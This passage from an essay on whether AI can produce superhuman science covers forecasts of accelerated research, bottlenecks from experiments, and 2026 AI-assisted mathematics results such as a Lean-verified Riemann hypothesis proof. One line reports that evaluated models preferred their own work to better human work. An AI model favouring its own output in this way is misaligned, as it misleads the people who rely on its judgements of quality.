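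In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, developers can't train larger models because they run out of electrical power. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would produce more than three hundred years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows 10¹⁴-fold. They think there is a roughly even chance that improvements in AI software could speed up further improvements like this.

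The simple formula gives about 280 years of progress in the conservative scenario and about 625 in the aggressive one, so ten million times more research effort only about doubles the progress. Because returns fall, the forecast is less sensitive to the growth of AI than one might expect from such large numbers, and it is hard to get much beyond a few centuries of progress in a decade.

So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand. (They once give that scenario's growth as ten billion-fold, but five to the tenth power is about ten million.) This allowance is the weakest part of the model because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments, which may not be true when a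 question needs a measurement that nobody has made.

### When thinking is only part of the work

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses what else research needs in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence:

- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
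- Data may be missing, as when particle physicists have no accelerator powerful enough.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead.
- People and institutions slow things down, through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws allow no exceptions.

Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many of these limits over time, but never physical law. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. His company sells AI, but his forecast is still much more modest than one based on computer speed alone.

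Simple arithmetic shows why he doesn't expect more. Suppose a two-year project consists of a year of thinking and a year of experiments. If the thinking becomes free and instant, the project still takes a year, so it is only twice as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, the project as a whole becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. With p at one-half and s at 1,000, that is 1.998. Even if thinking takes up 90% of the time, a mind a thousand times faster speeds up the project only about tenfold.

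This assumes that a better mind needs just as many experiments. But in the earlier example of a thousand equally likely theories, choosing experiments well reduced the number needed from about 500 to ten. If 500 experiments take a year, ten take about a week. If thinking were also instant, the two-year project would be about a hundred times faster.

The ten experiments have to happen one after another, because each depends on the result of the one before. If each takes a month, all ten take ten months. A laboratory that could run all thousand tests at once would finish in a month with hardly any planning. Where experiments are cheap, buying more equipment may therefore speed up research as much as a better mind would.

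### Thirty minutes of planning in a 31-day project

A chemistry project from October 2026 gives some idea of what takes time in research. Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a Molecule.one platform that plans reactions and directs a robotic laboratory. They asked the system to find a valuable new reaction that works in a single container. It proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks of drugs would join by a carbon-carbon bond. According to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, the AI conceived and validated the reaction in 31 days.

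According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, the project began on 2 October, and within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan. On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, and chemists then revised the plan. The robots started work two days later, and Maria finished analysing the results six days after that. The nitrogen atom had stayed in place in nearly every case.

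Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in almost all the experiments were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI had foreseen this. One experiment the AI had planned happened to avoid the combination, and it worked. The chemists and the AI then planned another round with a different ingredient. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, as did six of seven later tests that ran the whole process in one container. Inc. Russia reports that by the end the researchers had made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues.

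If the AI had come up with its first idea and planned the 384 experiments instantly, the project would have taken about 28 days instead of 31. Faster thinking could have saved more, because the chemists also spent some of those 28 days thinking. The number of robots was probably not the main obstacle. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* puts the laboratory's capacity at 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, 384 reactions would take less than six hours.

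The clearest waste of time was the first round of experiments, which failed because the ingredients were badly chosen. A better chemist, human or artificial, might have avoided this, so the project is some evidence that good judgment saves laboratory time as well as thinking time. But it isn't clear that anyone could have predicted the failure from published work. The AI also misread some of the papers it cited, a problem that more laboratory equipment would not have fixed.

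Molecule.one hopes to run thousands of projects like this at once. No single project would finish sooner, but chemists would get many more reactions each month, at least until the projects began to duplicate one another. Other laboratories might find this harder. Tyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026), of the company Onepot AI, describe making molecules as the main constraint on early drug research because it is slow, expensive and hard to automate for many kinds of molecule.

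### What becomes scarce when reasoning is cheap

Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory goes further in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) and supposes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that needs only a computer. Researchers would then have more plausible hypotheses than they could test. Progress would depend on choosing the right ones to test, getting access to instruments and materials, and working out which claims the results support. Someone would also have to take responsibility for acting on those claims.

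More computing doesn't necessarily lead to better hypotheses. DeBardeleben describes an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of connected concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system further from its starting point, and it mostly found new connections among existing concepts. An unexpected measurement might have been more useful than another thousand rounds. DeBardeleben also warns that all the proposals on a list can look good yet rest on the same mistaken assumption, and suggests that laboratories keep some time free for experiments that could expose it.

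One objection is that AI should make choosing and checking easier too, since both involve reasoning. DeBardeleben answers that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority to act has to come from an institution the public can hold to account. This answer is good for measurements and for decisions such as whether to approve a drug, but less convincing for choosing hypotheses. DeBardeleben notes that AI systems are still unreliable at ranking hypotheses, but better systems could overcome that weakness.

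If physical access is the main constraint, research that needs no experiments should speed up first. DeBardeleben's evidence includes progress on the degree–diameter problem, which is to find the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. Mathematicians keep a table of the best known networks for 126 combinations of those two numbers. Between January and 7 October 2026 they recorded 192 improvements to 80 of the entries. This was much faster than in earlier years, but older records are incomplete, so the table doesn't prove that AI caused the rise.

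AI research also happens mostly on computers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for each day of human work. This is very different from MacAskill and Moorhouse's measure of AI research effort, because a day of AI work may contribute much less than a day of a researcher's work. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, though DeBardeleben points out that more computing power could partly explain this and that more experiments don't always mean more progress.

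### The case for a slower pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades rather than years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged whole factories around many small motors and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will need similar changes to make good use of AI, and that people can learn how to make them only by trying.

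*Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) makes a related argument about research. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to without making correspondingly more progress, so a shortage of papers is not what limits them. Using AI to produce even more would be like widening a road when the traffic is waiting at a tollbooth. It also warns that AI could prolong the use of a bad theory by improving its predictions. Ancient astronomers made the Earth-centred system more accurate by adding circles to the planets' paths. With AI, they could have kept doing this for longer, with less reason to look for a better theory.

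This is strong evidence against counting papers as progress, and it fits Chu and Evans's finding about crowded fields. It is weaker evidence about how minds much better than ours would do, because past growth in papers came from adding people of roughly the same ability. A more capable mind might notice what thousands of papers had missed, or see that the theory was wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that the slowest field doesn't limit how fast all the others advance. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, there could be a century's worth of progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. That may be true on average, but most people would hope for a century of progress to include medicine.

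Their better reply is that if laboratory time is the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse existing data. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of bacteria's defences against viruses. Biologists first noticed it in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. A better mind could probably have shortened that delay but not removed it, because biologists first had to find out by experiment what CRISPR was for and how it worked.

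A century of progress in ten years therefore looks plausible in mathematics and computing. In medicine it would also require much shorter trials, which better ideas can sometimes make possible. In early trials of AIDS drugs, researchers waited to see which patients fell ill or died. Once they knew that the amount of virus in the blood predicts illness, they could judge a drug within 24 to 48 weeks. But they could learn this only from the records of patients who had later become ill. A superintelligence might find a similar early sign for dementia or ageing in existing records. If the records don't contain one, it would have to wait years for patients to grow older.

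## Discoveries made by AI, and how far people have followed them

AI has made its most impressive discoveries in mathematics, where research doesn't require following patients for years. These discoveries bear on both senses of superhuman science, because they raise the questions of whether people could have made them without a machine and whether people can follow them now. The hardest case on both counts is the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026.

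### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Primes get rarer as numbers get larger. A quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. For x above about 2,657, the error is always less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

where ln x is the natural logarithm of x. For a million, this limit is about 550. The formula gives 78,628 primes and the true count is 78,498, so the actual error is 130. For a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes. Errors of roughly this size are what one would expect from chance. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the number of heads will typically miss half a million by a few hundred.

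Bernhard Riemann put the idea differently in 1859, using what mathematicians now call the zeta function. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains that the function is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, which is about 1.645 when s is 2. Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and extended the function to values of s for which the sum has no finite total. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to prove. Under the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these zeros contributes to the error in the estimate, and the larger its real part, the faster its contribution grows.

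### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a wider family of functions.

The approach came from Alpöge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces it to 1969, when Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions.

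Mathematicians show that a zero is repeated by differentiating. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at 3. But a whole number such as 12 has no derivative, so nobody could copy Stepanov's method directly. Alpöge had two ideas for a substitute that worked in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude towards the real problem that most resembled the simplified one. The substitute was a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that number theorists already knew, with each lift taking the place of one repetition.

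To deal with primes up to X, Claude then proposed a chain of length √X, which is 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this passage of the note, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Alpöge says Claude made tens of suggestions as surprising as this one and "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

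Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison seems about right, but it makes the credit hard to divide. Claude had worked on the hypothesis in the summer without Alpöge's plan, and Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that it failed after trying more than 600 approaches. Claude may have improved between the two attempts, so the failure doesn't prove that it needed the plan.

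### How people checked a proof that nobody had read

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and the steps before it. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came first.

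This could still go wrong if the kernel had a bug or the code proved something other than the Riemann hypothesis. The day after the announcement, the two organisations that coordinate Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that neither had happened. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers ran several kernels written in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of the kernels come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a wrong proof.

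To check the statement of the hypothesis, they compared it with the one already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described that formalization more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen the wording. People can read the statement even though they can't read 17 million lines of proof.

Mathematicians had used Lean to check important proofs before, but usually ones they had written themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked the Lean community in 2021 to check a complicated new proof. Terence Tao later organised volunteers to formalise a proof that he and three colleagues had found. Computational Complexity (2026) says he did so just to show it was possible. In both cases, people understood the argument before the computer checked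 it, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked before people understood it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped with the verification, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians had never before known that a proof was correct without knowing what the proof was.

### What mathematicians made of it

Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, disagreed, although he tells his students that understanding is the goal. According to Hindustan Times, he borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library containing every possible book. In this image, Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way. Calegari wrote that a proof and the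 understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

The image of a library of every possible book is a fair defence of Alpöge's honesty, but it makes the discovery sound like luck. Such a library holds far more false proofs than true ones, so the achievement is knowing where to look.

James Maynard of Oxford was excited that the problem was solved, but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians mainly wanted to know *why* it was true. They had already written hundreds of papers that assume it. Those results now have a secure foundation, which is valuable even if nobody ever reads the proof, but doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true.

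His Oxford colleague Jonathan Keating was more astonished than disappointed. He had never expected to see a proof of even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a much weaker result, in his lifetime, and OpenAI had announced one six weeks earlier. He called the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

### Whether people could have found the proof

Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years without proving it, but a person may also have been close, so their failure may not show a limit of the human mind. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a proof without using AI. He was trying to cover a larger family of functions than Alpöge's result did. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft online.

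Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Conrad, Masullo's former supervisor, calls Masullo's draft proof credible and without major gaps. But within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find possible problems in it. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 still contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems. Masullo had planned to spend another year on the draft. If he can repair it, he will have done without AI something that people cannot do, according to the argument for a species limit. His failure would leave the question open, because other people might have succeeded later.

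The quasi-Riemann proof gives some idea of what human mathematicians had been missing. Under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the zeros all stay to the left of some fixed boundary below 1, but they need not all lie at 1/2. kwnorton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that OpenAI's manuscripts give a boundary of 7/8 and, by another argument, a weaker one of 11/12. Ignoring smaller factors, a boundary of 7/8 means the error in estimating the number of primes up to x grows no faster than x to the power of 7/8. For primes up to 10⁸⁰, that allows an error of about 10⁷⁰, compared with about 10⁴⁰ under the full Riemann hypothesis.

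When researchers analysed this proof, they found many familiar ideas. Keating said it used things that people had toyed with but hadn't had "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". A lack of mental capacity, unlike a lack of courage, could be a limit of the human species, if there were too many pieces for anyone to consider together. But Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had condensed the argument to half a page. Some of its techniques also came from earlier work by Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn. People could presumably have found an argument that a specialist can fit on half a page, though recognising it afterwards is much easier than finding it.

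At first glance, Keating thought the full proof used "completely different ingredients". Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is new theory and how much is existing technique. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields. If the full proof contains a concept that nobody had come close to, it will be better evidence of a species limit than anything in the quasi-Riemann proof.

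Alpöge suspects the opposite. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy", and he expects someone to find a simpler route that makes most of the argument unnecessary. If he is right, people spent 167 years overlooking something they were able to think of, as physicists may have done with quantum computers.

The clearest difference between people and machines so far is speed. In Alpöge's timeline, less than six weeks passed between OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Tao had recently guessed that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI.

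### Whether people can follow it

In an interview recorded before this proof existed, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave two reasons why people might fail to understand a machine's proof. It may be badly explained, which could be fixed, or it may be too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime, in which case people could never understand it.

The original code certainly looked like a case of the second. Alpöge even wrote that an ordinary version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which at ten pages a day would take about 68 years to read. Three days later he said that this figure was a joke. He also admitted that the code "is full of garbage". The proof then shrank remarkably fast:

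| Version | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| Rewritten Lean code, for readers | 25 November | about 300,000 lines |
| Rewritten Lean code, compact | 25 November | about 76,000 lines |
| Michael Rubinstein's account in ordinary mathematics, incomplete | 22 November | 265 pages |
| Two longer accounts, written with AI | by early December | 1,155 and 1,687 pages |

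Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic made the two shorter Lean versions with Claude. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers had already tried deleting everything the final theorem didn't use, but this removed only about 8% of the code. Sernau replaced each definition with its full contents, which turned thousands of separate files into one long argument. He and Claude could then remove repetition between files before repackaging the argument. They also found different proofs for some parts.

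The volunteers had found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. The length of the code is therefore a poor guide to how hard the ideas are. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof, which computer scientists call the de Bruijn factor, can be very large.

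Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, explains the core of the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas, which is to build mathematical objects that are highly divisible yet limited in size. These two properties conflict. For example, if 2 divides a whole number ten times over, the number must be zero or at least 1,024 in size, so showing that it is smaller than 1,024 proves that it is zero. The repeated divisibility plays a part similar to that of the repeated zeros in Stepanov's proof.

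At ten pages a day, even the 1,687-page account would take less than six months to read. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, expects mathematicians to get a readable version below 10,000 pages and perhaps below 1,000. So Litt's first reason, bad explanation, seems to be the main obstacle. But AI did much of the work on the longer accounts, and nobody has fully reviewed them. When Sernau released the compact version, no mathematician had read all of it. And someone who can check each step may still not see why the whole argument works.

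On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof's method to another family of zeta functions. Its code assumes three results from the literature, and checkers still have to confirm that the code's versions match the published theorems.

### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. The computer then checked that each arrangement could be replaced with something simpler without making the map any easier to colour. A smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't exist, because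 replacing one of its arrangements would produce a smaller map that also needs five.

People understood this strategy from the start but couldn't check all the cases by hand. Another team cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof assistant similar to Lean to check the whole proof. But Tao points out that mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof.

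Fifty years without a short explanation is some evidence that certain truths don't have one. It is weak evidence that the limits of human minds are the problem, because a superintelligence might find nothing shorter either. The Riemann proof was harder to understand at first, since not even Claude, which wrote it, could explain the whole strategy. But the proof became about 230 times shorter in five days, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from how it was written.

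### Discoveries that people followed quickly

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found arrangements with somewhat more pairs, but he conjectured that the maximum grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n¹·⁰¹. The model found a counterexample, a family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to some fixed power above 1.

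AI also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that move points using polynomials. One such rule moves the point (x, y) to (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first coordinate moves it back. This rule can change a region's shape but not its area. The conjecture said that if a rule multiplies all areas, or volumes in higher dimensions, by the same amount, another polynomial rule can undo it. The counterexample multiplies all volumes by the same amount but sends two different points to the same place, so no rule can undo it.

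Both results were easier to follow than the Riemann proof, partly because they are counterexamples. To check the second, a mathematician only has to multiply out some polynomials and substitute two points. People may have missed such examples because they believed the conjectures and spent their effort trying to prove them. If so, a machine that tries unpopular ideas can make a discovery even if people can think everything it can. Speed also helps, because there are a huge number of possible examples to search.

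The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a better test of understanding, because it needed a proof. Aaronson and another computer scientist, Andris Ambainis, proposed it in 2008 to explain when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. They conjectured that if a low-degree polynomial with many variables varies enough in value, at least one variable must have a large influence on it. An ordinary computer can then look for influential parts of the input and read those first, so on most inputs to a problem without special structure, it doesn't need exponentially more reads than a quantum computer.

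In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running a model from Anthropic, had proved a conjecture about quantum computers. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The key step is a new inequality, which the system proved by pairing strings of zeros and ones. The proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

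Aaronson wrote in November that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it himself. That is common in mathematics, where people often rely on specialists in neighbouring fields. The conjecture had been open for 18 years, but specialists could follow the proof soon after seeing it, so the difficulty was in finding it.

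People have sometimes improved on AI discoveries. In the summer, Claude tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but obtained a result on a related problem about the zeta function. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then obtained the same result by a more intuitive method and went further. He compared Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, whereas people dig carefully because they want to know how it got there.

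Results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, have been harder to follow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can develop an infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI used around 10,000 AI agents to show that it can if an outside force acts on the fluid. Almost a month later, mathematicians were still trying to work out what the proof added to their understanding. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a stronger result that needs no outside force. Their 79-page paper is a normal length for mathematics, but the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released. Human proofs of this difficulty can take years to digest, so a few months of incomplete understanding are no sign of a limit to the human mind.

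### Designs that took months to interpret

In physics and engineering, machines have produced designs that worked before anyone knew why. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025), in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program called Urania to design instruments that detect ripples in space by comparing laser beams that have travelled along different paths. Urania started with a large, general network of lasers and mirrors and adjusted the settings to reduce noise. Its best designs outperformed the leading human plans for the next generation of detectors. They could let astronomers see up to about 3.7 times as far, and so observe up to 50 times the volume of space.

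Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist who helped design the existing LIGO detectors, recalled that early designs from this kind of program looked alien and had no sense of symmetry or beauty. His team took months to understand one of them, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. The ring reduced quantum noise by a principle that, here too, was already known. Russian physicists had worked it out decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment. Adhikari thought the idea could have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive if its designers had known about it from the start. The designs exist only as simulations, so a real detector might not do as well.

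A much simpler device was harder to explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to program a chip to tell two musical tones apart. He tested random circuits on the chip, kept the best, mixed and altered them, and repeated this for thousands of generations. The final circuit used fewer than 40 of the chip's components and had no clock, which an engineer would normally have used to measure time. Five of the components had no wired connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well without them. It apparently relied on physical side effects that engineers try to avoid. Thompson and a colleague later explained much of its behaviour, though not every detail. The unexplained details concerned the peculiarities of one chip, so they seem a poor example of a truth beyond the human mind.

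### Physics without a proof checker

Physicists are also disputing a preprint on quantum gravity written with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Lean can't settle the dispute, because it could check that a theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but no proof checker can check that space and time obey those assumptions. Matt Pines, the head of Physical Superintelligence, makes the same distinction, saying that physicists, unlike mathematicians, have to confirm a calculation by experiment. Most of the direct experiments on quantum gravity are out of reach.

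A correct theory of quantum gravity that the model could explain would come close to meeting the test that Deutsch accepted for a true general intelligence. We would learn little from a disputed theory, because physicists who couldn't make sense of its argument would struggle to tell whether it was too deep for them or wrong without a proof checker or an experiment.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that the best models are much weaker at ordinary research than their skill at mathematics suggests. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing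 a data centre.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Yet UA.News reports that Physical Superintelligence used early access to Fable 5.2, the better of the two models, for its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

A model that mostly reuses existing ideas can still do very well in mathematics, if those ideas can be combined into proofs that nobody has put together. It seems less likely to come up with a concept that human minds can't form. Working in mathematics also makes up for some of the model's other faults. A model working in Lean can't mistake an invalid proof for a valid one, because Lean's kernel rejects it, and the model can try again thousands of times using only computing power. By contrast, Epoch's researchers had to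 read the work themselves to find out what was wrong with it.

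## Forms a superhuman science could take

People posed most of the problems AI has solved so far, and they can at least read the answers. A science that much more capable minds developed for themselves might have less in common with ours. It could take at least five forms, from faster human science to something nobody can yet describe, and one system could combine several.

### The same science, faster

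A machine could use today's concepts and methods but work faster. An early example is Adam, a robot that studied what particular genes do in yeast and produced results a yeast biologist could easily follow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam started with rival hypotheses, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover something new by carrying out this whole cycle.

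King expects AI scientists to make research faster, cheaper and easier to reproduce. Even this familiar kind of science could advance too quickly for people to keep up. If it made a century of progress in ten years, it would make fifty years' worth during a student's five-year doctorate.

But AI that speeds up research may also make it narrower. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, cites a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but their work as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% smaller. AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so it may draw researchers towards questions that many others already study. The study examined people using AI tools, though, and machines that choose their own questions need not concentrate on the same ones.

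### A science without disciplines

Nobody can learn every field, so a discovery that needs ideas from two distant fields can't be made until someone knows both. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, while others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. No paper had connected the two findings. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and later experiments supported the idea. A system that had read the papers in every field could look for such connections all the time.

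*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) describes a program that searches for hypotheses scientists are unlikely to think of. The program uses a map that links materials, their properties and the people who have written about them. If many researchers have worked on both a drug and a disease, someone will probably soon think of trying the drug on the disease. Sourati and Evans first checked that the map could predict what people would do, using it to pick 50 existing drugs as likely treatments for COVID-19 based on papers published before 2020. Within a year, up to 38% of these drugs were in clinical trials, compared with 10% of those picked by a method that ignored who had written the papers.

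They then reversed the method to avoid ideas that people would soon have. The program scores each hypothesis on how plausible the literature makes it and on how many steps through shared authors separate its two parts. A setting from −1 to 1 controls the balance between the two scores. At 0 only plausibility counts, and higher settings favour ideas that are far from any group of experts. As the setting increased, scientists published fewer of the suggestions and usually took longer to reach the ones they did publish. The quality of the suggestions declined much less until the setting neared 0.4, when it fell sharply. The best range was usually 0.2 to 0.3, where an idea was unlikely to occur to anyone but still likely to be good.

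Sourati and Evans couldn't test all these ideas in a laboratory, so they judged quality from physical theory and databases of how proteins interact. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, checking their program's selections against later papers. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring ideas, which can form 3,353,896 different sets of three. A person considering one set a minute, eight hours a day, would need 19 years to consider them all. Using only papers from before 2025, the program selected less than 1% of the possible combinations, and these included combinations from 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. Most of that success probably came from predicting what researchers were about to do anyway. When the program favoured ideas far from any existing group of authors, it found strictly new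 combinations at 3.24 times the chance rate. This lower figure excludes any good ideas that people haven't reached yet, because the test counts only combinations that appear in published papers.

A system without disciplines could also consider far more hypotheses at once. King notes that AI systems can already track the probabilities of a very large number of hypotheses, and he imagines thousands of AI scientists working on a single problem. If a thousand explanations are equally likely and a person can seriously consider only seven, the chance that the true one is among those seven is 0.7%. A system that keeps all thousand doesn't have to discard the true one before the evidence is available.

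This helps only if the true explanation is on the list. In 1900, a list of a thousand small changes to Newton's law of gravity would not have included general relativity. Both programs recombine ideas that people already have, so people can understand their suggestions. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls this kind of AI a "cultural alien", unfamiliar but understandable, as opposed to a cognitive alien, whose predictions no human scientist could understand.

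### A story about scientists who can't follow science

Ted Chiang imagined a world with cognitive aliens in *The Evolution of Human Science* (2000). The story is written as an editorial for a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. Discoveries now come from "metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them when they were embryos. Metahumans share their findings by "digital neural transfer", which ordinary brains can't use. The journals print translations, but these puzzle even the most brilliant humans. Human scientists spend their time deciphering metahuman texts and taking metahuman devices apart.

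Chiang doesn't explain why metahuman science is so hard to follow. Its theories might have too many parts for a human to hold in mind. The metahumans might have no theories in our sense, only very good ways to predict and control things. Or their theories might lose something essential when anyone puts them into words.

### Theories with too many parts

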